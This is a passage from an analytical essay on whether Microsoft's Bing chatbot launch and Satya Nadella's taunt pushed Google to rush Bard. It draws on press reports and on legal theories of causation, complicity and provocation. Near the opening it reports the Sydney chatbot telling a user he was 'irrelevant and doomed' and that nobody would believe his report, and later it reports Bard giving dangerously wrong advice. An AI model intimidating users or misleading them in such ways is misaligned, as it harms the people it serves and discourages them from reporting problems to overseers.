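But a user in India had apparently discovered something similar months earlier. On 23 November 2022 he complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed" and said nobody would listen if he reported it. Mollman notes that Fortune could not confirm the replies were authentic. Microsoft said Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models. It said it had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020 and that the tests had helped it prepare the new Bing.

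People later disputed which model Microsoft had tested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said in 2024 that some of his colleagues believed the 2022 tests in India had used an early version of GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, the NZ Herald reported. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, say in a letter to Altman that Microsoft later reversed its denial. Microsoft says that the two companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them to review GPT-4. That statement and Kokotajlo's account could both be true if the review came after the tests in India.

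If the November complaint came from a test of that model, Microsoft had a warning about nearly the same product it launched in February. But a complaint on a support forum doesn't prove that senior executives knew. The Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on, according to Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who helped bring the complaint to light.

Microsoft did take precautions. It limited the first release, built filters, and capped the length of conversations within weeks, after finding that very long ones confused the model. As far as is known, its early mistakes caused more embarrassment than harm. The evidence suggests that its leaders wanted speed and accepted a fair amount of risk to their users and reputation, which supports the charge that Microsoft itself raced. It is much weaker evidence of what Microsoft intended for Google, although a company that accepts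 such risks in its own product is unlikely to have worried much about the same risks in a competitor's.

### Speaking openly and staying silent

Suppose another company launched the same product on the same day, with the same hope that Google would have to respond, but its chief executive talked only about better search results. Comparing the two companies shows how much Nadella's openness affected Microsoft's blame.

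Nadella's remarks are first of all evidence of what Microsoft wanted. They make its aim much easier to prove, but they don't make it worse, just as confessing to a theft doesn't make the theft worse. If critics blamed Microsoft more simply because he admitted his aim, other executives would learn to hide theirs. The public would then have to wait for internal documents, which may take years to appear, as Scott's email did.

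The remarks may also have added to the pressure on Google, since a public challenge can change what a rival expects. Microsoft caused any such added pressure, and the silent company would not have. In the earlier invented example, there was a 45% chance that Google would rush only if Microsoft launched. If the product alone accounted for 40 of those points and the remarks for the other 5, the silent company would have contributed eight ninths as much to Google's haste. The extra ninth would add to Microsoft's blame only if its executives could have expected the remarks to have that effect.

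Lastly, the remarks express an attitude. A motorist who drives through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian has done one inconsiderate thing, and if he laughs about it he has done another. Nadella said that the day Google danced would be "a great day", without mentioning anyone who might be hurt if Google rushed. Someone defamed by a chatbot released in a hurry could reasonably take offence at that.

But Nadella was teasing Google in a friendly interview, not laughing at people AI had harmed, and on the same day he talked about the need for AI to respect social norms. The meaning of the launch, in Scanlon's sense, also depends on Microsoft's actual reasons, and the silent company would have had the same ones. The boast could show that Nadella was giving little thought to public safety at that moment, but an executive who didn't boast might have thought about it even less.

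Openness can count in a firm's favour. Nadella's candour gave regulators, journalists and Google a chance to object before the competition went further. A chief executive who publicly urged caution while privately hoping to rush Google into a mistake would have behaved worse than Nadella, because he would have misled the people he was putting at risk.

The silent company would therefore deserve nearly as much blame as Microsoft. Nadella's remarks added only perhaps a little pressure on Google and some tactlessness towards people who had no part in the contest.

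## Whether Microsoft changed what Google did

By the time Nadella spoke, Google had already decided much of what it would do. His remarks could add to the pressure only on decisions it had not yet made.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's leaders declare a "code red" and begin to relax their product reviews |
| 20 January 2023 | The New York Times reports that Google plans faster reviews and will accept more risk |
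| 23 January | Microsoft announces its further investment in OpenAI |
| 6 February | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February | Microsoft launches the new Bing, and Nadella makes the remark about dancing |
| 8 February | Google holds an event in Paris, and shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fall after an error in a Bard demonstration comes to light |
| February | Google employees warn against releasing Bard |
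| March | Two reviewers advise Google to hold Bard back, and senior leaders approve the release |
| 21 March | Google opens Bard to some members of the public |

The Bing launch came ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and six weeks before the public could use Bard. It can't explain what Google did in those first ten weeks unless Google expected the launch.

### Google's reviews before the Bing launch

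Google already had chatbots in 2022. It had announced one called Meena in 2020 but thought it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of the New York Times report that quoted Schillace's email. Google had also let a small number of people try a later system, LaMDA.

ChatGPT's success made waiting look risky. Less than two weeks after its release, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met to discuss the company's AI plans, according to the January Times article, which Deccan Herald republished. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the council that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI, and he asked its members to fast-track projects. Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, described the meeting to her staff in a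 recording that the Times reviewed. She recalled that Walker asked the executives for their concerns and then said, "Let's get in line." Some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards.

Gennai held her own meeting in December. Google scores its products for readiness in several categories, and engineers still had to reach 100% in some, such as child safety. But Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%. Her remarks appear in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former workers. The workers also said that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

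On 20 January the Times reported a more formal change. In an internal presentation, Google set out a "Green Lane" that would push the employees who check products for fairness to approve them faster, and said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. The company planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features.

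Google planned to lower its standards unevenly and to be most careful in search, the business that Nadella was about to challenge. The presentation listed accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation as priorities for the search demonstration. For other products Google set a lower bar, aiming to curb problems such as hate and misinformation rather than prevent them.

Nadella's words on 7 February cannot have caused any of these changes. The launch he was preparing could have contributed to them, because the technology site The Information had reported in early January that Microsoft was building a chatbot into Bing. But the code red and Gennai's meeting came before that report. Unless Google had private information about Microsoft's plans, it began to loosen its reviews because of ChatGPT.

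### The decision to open Bard

Google employees called the announcement of Bard "rushed" and "botched" in internal messages that CNBC obtained, according to gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement*. Some blamed Pichai for raising expectations that their colleagues could not meet at the Paris event two days later. Bard then made an error in the demonstration, and Alphabet's shares fell.

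That month an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers contradicted themselves or were badly wrong on simple facts. Shortly before the public release, Google asked staff to test the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar", and others reported that it gave advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving that could have killed someone.

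In March two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she had overruled the evaluation.

Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and added more risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, and that they had approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google also said it had limited the release because of its internal debates.

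These accounts disagree mainly about whether Gennai made the risks look smaller, and comparing the two versions of the document would show whether she did. Her explanation of why the reviewers should not have made a recommendation is consistent with the claim that she removed it. By her account, people with an interest in launching also took part in the final decision, but that is common in companies and doesn't prove that they decided badly.

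The word "experiment" is hard to interpret. A company that releases a product to a limited group, with warnings, reduces the danger. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, Google's leaders had chosen the word in December to get the public to excuse a faulty product. Some employees thought that Google had tested Bard enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

Even so, Google probably raced in the sense used here. It had held back similar systems for years. After a competitor's success, it changed its reviews and opened Bard to the public 111 days after ChatGPT appeared, against the advice of two of its reviewers.

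### ChatGPT, the investment, the launch and the taunt

ChatGPT is by far the most likely reason Google started to move faster. It explains the timing of the code red, and people close to Google cite it. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, told Bloomberg that he saw positive changes from "OpenAI pushing Google's buttons". An anonymous former employee told Fox Business that colleagues who wanted to examine Bard's data more closely were refused because "we are losing to ChatGPT". Google replied that these were old claims from one person and misrepresented how it launches products. The quotation rests on one person's word, but several of the people who spoke to Bloomberg and the Times described the same pressure.

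Microsoft also had a part in ChatGPT, because it had been funding OpenAI since 2019. Without that money, OpenAI might have released ChatGPT later or not at all. Microsoft may therefore have affected Google more through its early investment than through anything it did in February 2023. But Scott's email contains no sign that Microsoft invested to provoke Google. The larger investment of January 2023 came after Google had begun to change its reviews, so at most Google learned from it that OpenAI could afford a long contest.

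The effect of the Bing launch is the hardest to estimate. Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, and complaints that the announcement was rushed suggest that Google may have wanted to go first. A Google employee working on AI said that week that the company had accelerated its projects and was "trying to respond super quickly" (Sraders, 2023, *Despite a rocky start, Google’s A.I. chatbot Bard could beat out Microsoft’s*). The employee didn't say when the acceleration had begun, or whether Google was responding to Microsoft or to OpenAI.

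Microsoft may also have made it harder for Google to slow down again. By late February Google had good reasons to wait. Bard had embarrassed it in public, its own staff were objecting, and Sydney had shown what could go wrong with a chatbot in a search engine. If ChatGPT had been the only competitor, Google might have told investors that it would put a chatbot near its search engine when the technology was ready. That was harder to say once Bing had a chatbot. This is speculation, but it is the most plausible way the launch could have affected the March decision.

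The pressure from Bing continued after Bard opened. Bloomberg mentioned in April that Samsung was reportedly considering making Bing the search engine on its devices. In May Google announced dozens of AI features, and Fortune (2023) judged that many of them only kept it level with Microsoft and a growing number of other competitors.

Google moved slowly in search, though. In 2023 it offered written answers only to users who signed up for a trial, and it launched AI Overviews in May 2024, fifteen months after the new Bing. Pichai later told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that Google had spent a long time testing them, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). If Nadella hoped to quickly push Google into providing costly answers across its whole search business, he largely failed.

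The case that Microsoft changed what Google did is weakest for Nadella's taunt. Google had already announced Bard and arranged the Paris event when he spoke, so among the main events, the taunt could have influenced only the March decision. None of the Google employees quoted by Bloomberg, the Times and Fox Business mentions it. In the stag hunt, a taunt matters to a firm that is unsure whether its rival will race, but Google's uncertainty had ended in December.

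### What Google's leaders have said since

Soon after Bard opened to the public, Pichai told the New York Times that people would see Google "be bold and ship things" but also be very responsible (Fortune, April 2023). In June, Bloomberg asked him about Nadella's remark about making Google dance. Pichai said Nadella had probably made it "so that you would ask me this question" and called it part of the game.

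Pichai was more pointed in Bloomberg's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai and the Future of Search* (2024). When Chang asked who was really choosing the dance music, he replied that one way to do the wrong thing was to listen to noise and play "to someone else's dance music", and he agreed that Google was listening to its own. By May 2025 he was joking about it, saying he was fortunate to know the leaders of the other AI companies but that "only one of them has invited me to a dance" (Fortune, 2025).

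These denials are weak evidence, since a chief executive would hardly admit to investors that a competitor's teasing had changed his plans. Pichai's remarks about ChatGPT are more useful because they include a concession. At a conference in October 2025, he said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He explained that the product still had many issues when ChatGPT came out and that releasing it then would have carried "a lot of risk", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He also said that ChatGPT had excited him because he knew "the window had shifted".

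In April 2026 he gave another estimate on the podcast Cheeky Pint, saying that in some other universe Google probably shipped its version of ChatGPT "nine months later or something like that". He recalled that the internal version he saw was too toxic to release, and he thought Google's long attention to search quality had given it higher standards than OpenAI.

The two estimates lead to different conclusions. If "a few months" means three or four months after ChatGPT, Google would have released a chatbot at about the time it opened Bard, and nobody hurried it much. The other estimate, nine months after ChatGPT, would put the release at the end of August 2023, so competition brought it forward by about five months. Pichai was speaking loosely both times, years later, and he had reason to present Google as nearly ready and careful. Neither estimate separates Microsoft's effect from OpenAI's.

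He doesn't separate them in his account of the reorganisation either. According to PPC Land (2026), he said in May 2026 that after ChatGPT came out he merged Google's two main AI laboratories and began running weekly product reviews himself, so that the company could decide faster. He also attributed some of the low-quality AI material online to competition, which rewards companies for publishing before anyone has set standards. That comes fairly close to admitting that haste has drawbacks, though he was describing the industry, not Bard.

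Demis Hassabis, who runs the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, has spoken more openly about speed. He said that Google had perhaps been a little slow to commercialise its research, and that it then had to "be scrappier, be faster, ship things really quickly", according to The Mainstream's *Demis Hassabis admits rivals scaled Google’s AI breakthrough faster*. In an interview with Time shortly before the Bing launch, he had urged competitors to be more cautious.

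Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) reports that by January 2026 he thought commercial pressure was "actually driving the right type of behavior", because business customers were demanding stronger guarantees about safety and security. That is a fair point about companies that buy AI under contract, but it applies much less to Bard in 2023, which the public tried for free and had little means of checking.

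Google has since put OpenAI in a similar position. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman declared his own "code red" in December 2025 because of Google's Gemini models. A strong product seems to be enough to alarm a competitor, whether or not anyone boasts about it.

### Records that would settle the question

Google's internal release schedules would be the best evidence. If a plan from January already gave late March as the date for opening Bard, the Bing launch didn't bring it forward. If the date in that plan was May and someone changed it to March on 9 February, the launch very probably caused the change. Schedules from before and after the company learned of Microsoft's event would also show whether Google announced Bard early to get ahead of Bing.

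The records of the senior group that approved Bard would show what its members thought they would lose by waiting. They might have discussed ChatGPT's users, Bing's place in search, Alphabet's share price, or the need for public feedback. The two versions of the risk evaluation would show which dangers they heard about. To show that the taunt had an effect, an investigator would need messages in which Google's executives discussed Nadella's interview and then changed a decision.

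If Microsoft forecast Google's response before the launch, that forecast would show how much difference Microsoft expected to make. Notes for Nadella's interviews might show whether he planned the line about making Google dance. Such records may yet become public, as Scott's 2019 email did through the courts, but lawyers in cases about search contracts have little reason to look for them.

### When several causes are each enough

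Without those records, we can't rule out that ChatGPT and Bing were each enough to make Google release Bard early. Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient by itself. Suppose two pipes burst at the same moment and either would have flooded the cellar. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* a given act. This test works well for most accidents, but here it implies that neither pipe caused the flood, since each would have flooded the cellar without the other.

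In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright, developing an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed another test, which lawyers call the NESS test. Under it, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. One burst pipe, together with the absence of a drain and other ordinary facts about the cellar, is enough for a flood, but those facts would not be enough without the pipe. So the pipe is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the other pipe.

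To apply both tests to Google, suppose it opens Bard in March if the pressure to do so reaches 10 points on an invented scale.

| Pressure from ChatGPT | Pressure from Bing | Is Bing a cause on the but-for test? | Is Bing a cause on the NESS test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | No | Yes |
| 7 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 5 | No | No |

The tests give different results only in the top row, where either product alone would have been enough. In the bottom row, Bing adds pressure that isn't needed to move Google, and any sufficient set that includes Bing would still be sufficient without it. If the taunt adds 1 point, it makes no difference in any row on either test. The taunt would matter if ChatGPT supplied 6 points and Bing 3, since Google would then be exactly 1 point short.

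The NESS test has a weakness here if pressure can be divided. A critic could count only 9 of ChatGPT's 12 points, add the taunt's 1 point, and say that the taunt was necessary for that set to be sufficient. Some defenders of the test accept this reasoning when several factories pollute a river. But it would make almost any remark that encouraged Google a cause of Bard's release, including remarks that changed nothing. A critic who relies on it has shown only that Microsoft added to the pressure that others were already putting on Google.

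The Bing launch came too late to cause the code red or the loosened reviews, since Google had already made both changes in December. It therefore fails both tests for those changes, though it would have prompted them if Google had not already acted.

Whether Microsoft caused Google to open Bard is less clear, because the answer depends on how precisely one describes the event. Google would probably have released some chatbot in 2023 whatever Microsoft did. But racing means releasing *earlier* than otherwise, so the date and the amount of testing matter. If ChatGPT alone would have led Google to open Bard in May, and Bing moved the opening to March, then Microsoft caused two months of haste even on the but-for test. Microsoft would be responsible for those two months, and OpenAI for any haste that ChatGPT alone would have caused.

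The order of events makes it more likely that Microsoft's launch had a small effect on when Google released Bard than a large one. Google had already loosened its reviews, announced Bard and given it to selected testers by the time Bing was on the market. Two invented figures were given earlier for how much of the chance that Google would rush was due to the launch. The evidence favours the lower figure, a quarter, or an even smaller one.

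### Blame for a provocation that changed little

A critic may say that Microsoft's blame doesn't depend on whether it changed what Google did. In English law, someone who intentionally encourages a crime can be guilty even if nobody goes on to commit it, and many American states treat a person who solicits a crime in much the same way. He has done everything he meant to do, and only the other person's response, which he doesn't control, keeps him from being guilty of the crime itself.

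However, people do seem to care about results. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed two drunk drivers who swerve onto the pavement, where one kills a pedestrian and the other meets nobody. They drove equally badly, but most people blame the first far more. Nagel called this moral luck. He found it puzzling because it is hard to give up either the belief that the drivers are equally at fault or the tendency to blame one more.

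Part of the puzzle goes away if we separate blame for how someone acted from what he has to answer for. The driver who killed a man owes something to the man's family. The lucky driver has no such debt, but he should still lose his licence. Similarly, if Microsoft changed nothing at Google, it doesn't have to answer for Bard's false answers or for the reviewers losing their argument, but its attempt to provoke Google can still count against it as an aggravating factor.

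But a failed attempt is only as bad as its aim. If Nadella wanted Google to build a better search engine and Google ignored him, he failed at something harmless. There is little evidence that he wanted Google to respond carelessly, so the critic's better argument is about the risk that Microsoft knowingly took.

That risk depends on what Microsoft could expect at the time. In the earlier invented example, a shortened safety review cost outsiders $8 million on average. If Microsoft could see that its launch raised the chance of a shortened review by 5 percentage points, it imposed an expected cost of $400,000 on outsiders, even if Google ended up finishing the review. If Microsoft had good reason to think Google was already going as fast as it could, the expected cost was close to zero, and Microsoft bears almost no blame for imposing this risk.

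The Times article makes that defence harder to sustain. It appeared 18 days before the Bing launch, and anyone at Microsoft could read in it that Google was responding to competition by taking more risk. Before the launch, Altman, whose company made the model behind the new Bing, wrote publicly that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", called the change disappointing, and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

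Microsoft could have concluded from the article that Google was already hurrying and that one more competitor would make little difference. The article also described how Google was hurrying. If Microsoft read it and still promised something new every day, it had less reason to think it was starting a race, but it could hardly claim to have expected Google to respond only with better search results.

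## Whether Google's free choice clears Microsoft

Google's senior leaders decided in March 2023 to open Bard to the public, and Microsoft had no say in the decision. A defender of Microsoft can therefore accept that the Bing launch hurried that decision and still hold Google alone responsible for it. When an adult freely and knowingly does something, we usually blame that person and not whoever prompted it. If that principle has no exceptions, nobody can be to blame for inducing a rival to race, because the rival could always have refused.

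### The argument from voluntary intervention

Hart and Honoré gave the principle its best-known form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker didn't, even though there would have been no fire without the cigarette.

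A later act breaks the chain in this way only if it is free, informed and intended to bring about the result. People who act to escape danger don't break the chain. In an English case of 1773, a man threw a lighted firework into a covered market. Two people in turn threw it away to protect themselves, and it put out somebody else's eye. The court held the first thrower liable for the injury.

Google, by contrast, had six weeks between the Bing launch and the opening of Bard, and by waiting it risked money rather than physical injury. Its choice was also informed, at least if we count what the company as a whole knew. If the leaders who approved the release saw a softened account of the risks, Google's own staff had softened it.

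The requirement about intention helps Microsoft less. Google meant to release Bard early, so its free decision stands between the Bing launch and the early release. But Google didn't mean Bard to give anyone dangerous advice about scuba diving. On Hart and Honoré's account, a careless act often leaves the causal chain intact, so a critic could still trace an injury from such advice back to a firm that had pressed Google to hurry.

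Hart and Honoré also thought that people who talk others into things can bear some responsibility. They treated inducement as a separate kind of connection, in which one person acts *because of* another without being caused to act. The person who acts must understand what the inducer said or did, treat it as a reason, and decide only afterwards. The inducer must also have meant him to act in that way, unless the inducer merely gave advice.

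Google understood what Microsoft had done, but by the time the new Bing launched, Google had already decided to release a chatbot. The launch could have induced only the decisions Google had yet to make, which were when to release it and how much to test it. Microsoft may have induced Google to release Bard somewhat sooner, but it probably didn't induce Google to release it badly tested, since there is little sign that Nadella wanted a careless response.

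### Kadish on accomplices

The American legal scholar Sanford Kadish used a similar idea to explain why criminal law needs a separate doctrine for accomplices. If a free act doesn't legally count as caused by another person, a court can't convict someone who encouraged a burglary of causing it, and needs some other reason to hold him liable. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, finds that reason in the accomplice's intention. By intentionally helping with the burglary, the accomplice makes someone else's act his own.

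This answers the defender's main point, because an accomplice is liable even though the burglar acted freely. It also makes Microsoft's intention decisive. In one of Kadish's examples, a bedridden employee needs papers from his employer's safe, so he gives the combination to a man he knows to be a career burglar. He realises the man may come back and rob the safe, but decides the papers are worth the risk. The man does rob it, but under the ordinary rule the employee isn't an accomplice, because he was reckless about the robbery and didn't intend it. Microsoft's position is similar if it wanted Google's users and saw only a risk that Google would cut its testing.

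Kadish questions the ordinary rule, asking why the law should punish people who recklessly kill someone but not people who recklessly help or encourage another person to do so. One reason against punishing them is that an accomplice should be as culpable as the crime requires. Kadish thinks this is no obstacle for crimes of recklessness, since the reckless helper then has the same fault as the person he helps. If Google's wrong was reckless haste, Microsoft could share that fault without having wanted any harm.

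Another reason is that people would find it hard to go about lawful business if they had to worry about every crime somebody else might commit as a result. A company with a good product might hold it back for fear of how a nervous competitor would react. Kadish replies that people could be counted as reckless only if they ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departed grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A barman who merely suspects a customer might drive home drunk wouldn't meet this test, but one who knows the risk is substantial and unjustifiable might. Someone whose help was trivial, such as a person who only washes the drunk customer's glass, should go free in any case.

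Kadish concludes that the real reason for the rule is an ethic of individualism, the belief that wrongs other people might commit shouldn't limit what a person may lawfully do. He considers this ethic deeply ingrained but open to question. He still doesn't recommend punishing reckless accomplices, because he thinks America overuses its criminal law. That is a good reason not to imprison people, but it doesn't affect whether we should think worse of a company. A critic can borrow Kadish's test and ask whether Microsoft ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk that Google would cut corners. Microsoft had some warning from the press that Google was accepting more risk, but it is much more doubtful that Microsoft's own launch added substantially to the risk of Google cutting corners.

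### Feinberg on causing voluntary actions

The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the argument's premise. In *Causing Voluntary Actions*, he held that one person can cause another to act voluntarily by giving them a reason. When a shop announces a half-price sale, it causes a queue, even though everyone in the queue chose to come. Any explanation of the queue would have to mention the sale.

On this view, Microsoft can't defend itself by saying that Google acted for its own reasons, because Microsoft may have supplied those reasons. Feinberg also held that the more predictable an act is, the less it breaks the causal chain, whether or not it is voluntary. A free choice that any analyst could have predicted therefore looks more like part of how the original act had its effect than like a new beginning.

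Hart and Honoré could reply that this is partly a dispute about words, since they also allow that a person may be responsible for what he induced someone else to do. But a critic who relies on their account of inducement has to prove that Microsoft intended Google to act as it did, while one who relies on Feinberg's account of causing does not.

But someone can cause another person's voluntary act without being to blame for it. Suppose a shopkeeper refuses to pay a gang for protection, knowing that the gang will probably break his windows. His refusal gives the gang its reason, but he has done nothing wrong. The predictability of the gang's response can show that his refusal led to the broken windows, but blaming him would require some fault in the refusal itself. Feinberg's reply therefore shows that Google's free choice doesn't clear Microsoft, but not that Microsoft is to blame. The critic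 still has to show that Google hurried because of Bing and that Microsoft had too weak a reason for adding to the pressure.

### Two drivers on a public road

Three American courts have disagreed about whether a driver who races another on a public road is responsible if the other crashes. The driver who didn't crash can argue that he never touched anybody and that the other driver chose freely to race and was steering his own car.

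Before dawn on 25 May 1957, Leroy Root and his coworker Lewis Hall left a bar in Pennsylvania in separate cars. According to the Superior Court of Pennsylvania's *Commonwealth v. Root* (1959), Hall suggested a race and Root refused. Hall later waved Root past him, and the two raced for several miles at 70 to 90 miles an hour. Near a bridge, Hall pulled out to pass Root, drove head-on into a truck and died. A jury convicted Root of involuntary manslaughter, and the Superior Court upheld the conviction.

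The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed Root's manslaughter conviction in *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961). The majority accepted that Root had driven recklessly and could be punished for that. But it held that manslaughter required his driving to be a direct cause of the death, and Hall's swerve was "not forced upon him by any act of the defendant". The judges contrasted an earlier case in which one racer had turned sharply across the other's path and driven him into a tree. Justice Eagen dissented, calling Hall's move "a natural reaction to the stimulus of the situation", which is close to Feinberg's point about predictable choices.

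The majority mentioned that Hall had issued the challenge, but it based its decision on the swerve, so its reasoning would apply equally if Root had issued the challenge. The case also reverses the roles a critic of Microsoft might expect, because the provoker died and prosecutors charged the man he provoked. Even so, the reasoning favours Microsoft. Google itself chose to open Bard, and Microsoft did nothing like turning across its path. Stealing Google's unfinished chatbot and publishing it would be closer to that.

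The Supreme Court of Iowa rejected this reasoning in *State v. McFadden* (1982). In April 1980, Matthew Sulgrove was speeding through Des Moines when he came up behind Michael McFadden, an acquaintance, who moved over and blocked him. The two drivers played what a witness called a game of cat and mouse, then drove side by side at 70 to 75 miles an hour. Sulgrove lost control, crossed into the oncoming lanes and hit another car. The crash killed him and Faith Ellis, a six-year-old passenger in the other car. McFadden's car touched neither vehicle, but the trial judge convicted him of manslaughter for both deaths, and the state supreme court upheld the convictions.

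The court held that Sulgrove's voluntary part in the race didn't by itself clear McFadden, because two people's acts can both be causes of one death. It saw no need for the stricter Pennsylvania test, since a conviction would still require recklessness and a foreseeable death. McFadden argued that Sulgrove had been driving dangerously before they met and would have crashed anyway. The court replied that the trial judge could find from the evidence that Sulgrove drove faster and more recklessly once he had a competitor, and wouldn't otherwise have crashed. Nobody appears to have proposed the race, and the court didn't ask who had started it.

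Microsoft's defenders make McFadden's argument when they say Google was already hurrying because of ChatGPT. The Iowa court's answer suggests that this defence fails if Bing made Google hurry even more, but succeeds if Google would have done the same things on the same dates without Bing.

The case also suggests how critics who excuse Google might still blame Microsoft. Manslaughter means killing another person, so Sulgrove did not commit it by causing his own death, and prosecutors could not treat McFadden as his accomplice in it. The court instead held McFadden responsible for what his own reckless racing had caused. Similarly, a critic who thinks Google did nothing wrong can't call Microsoft its accomplice, but can still ask what Microsoft's own haste led to.

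McFadden also claimed to have dropped out shortly before the crash. The court, quoting an Oregon decision, said that someone who starts such a race can't "turn his liability off like a light switch". It might have mattered if he had slowed down early enough for Sulgrove to notice and do the same. A firm that regretted starting a race would likewise have to slow down publicly, while its rivals still had time to change their plans.

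The Supreme Court of Delaware's *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968) was a civil case about compensation rather than punishment. Two teenagers, Ronald Bierczynski and Robert Race, were driving to work in separate cars. They came down a hill almost side by side at about twice the 25-mile-an-hour speed limit. Race, who was in the wrong lane, pulled back in behind Bierczynski, lost control and slid about 300 feet into a car that Cecil Rogers had stopped. Bierczynski stayed in his lane and stopped 35 feet short of the collision. The jury found both teenagers negligent, and the court upheld the award against both.

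The court explained that each racer is liable to an injured outsider for what the other does, because he has "induced and encouraged the tort" (a civil wrong). There was no evidence that either had proposed a race, and the court thought it unimportant whether they were technically racing. It was enough that Bierczynski might have deliberately kept up his speed to stop Race from passing. If the same rule applied to chatbots, Microsoft could be liable to people harmed by Bard's rushed release, even if they had never used Bing. But Google could equally be liable to people harmed by Bing.

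None of these decisions treats the provoker differently from other racers. Iowa's highest court had earlier said in *State v. Youngblut* that a driver may be guilty of manslaughter if he agrees to race on a city street and races recklessly, and someone dies as a result. McFadden's case shows that prosecutors don't need to prove an agreement, and in neither case did guilt depend on who had suggested the race. The critic can use the cases to show that one racer may be held responsible for another's free choice, but not that Microsoft was more to blame than any other developer that raced.

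### Where the comparison with road racing fails

Unlike product competition, road racing is unlawful in itself. The Iowa Code section *Drag racing prohibited* (2011) bans speed contests on public roads and aiding or abetting them. A judge in such a case doesn't have to ask whether the race benefited anyone. Applying the Delaware rule to ordinary business would make every bakery liable for whatever a competing bakery did to keep up with it.

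The Iowa section defines a speed contest as competing at speeds above the legal limit, so two drivers who race to the next town within the limit do not violate it. Product competition usually stays within limits too, and the critic's complaint is about firms that move faster than is safe. In early 2023 no law limited how fast firms could release chatbots, so a critic would have to say what the limit should have been.

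Delaware had no statute against road racing in 1968 either, but its court held that racing was negligent because a reasonably prudent person wouldn't do it. A critic could likewise ask what a reasonably careful company would have done in Microsoft's place. That question is fair but harder to answer, because the two teenagers were breaking a posted speed limit, whereas developers in 2023 disagreed about how much testing a chatbot needed.

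All the racers in these cases drove dangerously themselves, so the decisions don't cover a firm that took full care over its own product and only goaded a rival into haste. That firm resembles a bystander who shouts at two drivers to go faster. He may be to blame too, but the critic would need to show that he encouraged dangerous driving, since he did none himself.

### What provocation does for the one provoked

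If Microsoft did provoke Google, Google might say that this makes it less to blame. Homicide law has a partial defence of this kind, which *Provocation as Partial Justification and Partial Excuse* (Berman and Farrell, 2011) traces back to the twelfth century. Someone who intentionally kills in the heat of passion, after adequate provocation, is guilty not of murder but of manslaughter, which is still a serious crime.

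By the seventeenth century, English law had two requirements for a defence of provocation. The killer had to act in hot blood, so a man who took revenge after cooling down was a murderer. The provocation also had to be grave enough, and judges came to accept four kinds: a grossly insulting assault, an attack on a friend or relative, the unlawful imprisonment of an Englishman, and the sight of one's wife committing adultery. The list reflects the period's ideas about male honour, and modern critics have attacked the defence for that reason.

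Lawyers disagree about why the defence reduces the crime. Killing in self-defence is justified, meaning that it isn't wrong, while a killing by someone insane is wrong but excused, meaning that the killer isn't to blame. Most scholars regard provocation as a partial excuse because anger weakened the killer's self-control, but a few regard it as a partial justification because the victim's behaviour made the killing less wrong. Berman and Farrell argue that the defence needs both, so the provocation must make the killing less wrong and the killer's partial loss of control must make him less blameworthy.

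Garvey (2024) disagrees. *Provocation, Perception, Passion* proposes that passion may leave a killer wholly unable to avoid forming the intention to kill. On this theory, the killer may still be guilty of murder if he isn't in the habit of seeing the moral world as the state requires. But the theory also requires a loss of self-control, so it wouldn't help a company that planned its response in meetings either.

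Google could not meet the requirement of hot blood. Its executives may have been frightened, as the term "code red" suggests, but the company reviewed and tested Bard for weeks before opening it, so they had time to cool down. Google might reply that the pressure never let up, since Microsoft was promising something new every day. Continuing pressure can explain why a firm keeps making the same choice, but it doesn't show that the firm has lost the ability to choose. Firms have reviewers and committees partly to stop frightened people from deciding alone.

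Google also has nothing like a partial justification. The traditional categories of provocation all involve a serious wrong, and offering people a different search engine doesn't wrong Google. Moreover, a provoked killer usually kills the person who provoked him. The people at risk from a rushed chatbot were its users and people it might defame or mislead others about, and none of them had provoked Google. Even if Nadella's teasing had been a grave insult, it would have given Google no reason to treat these people less carefully.

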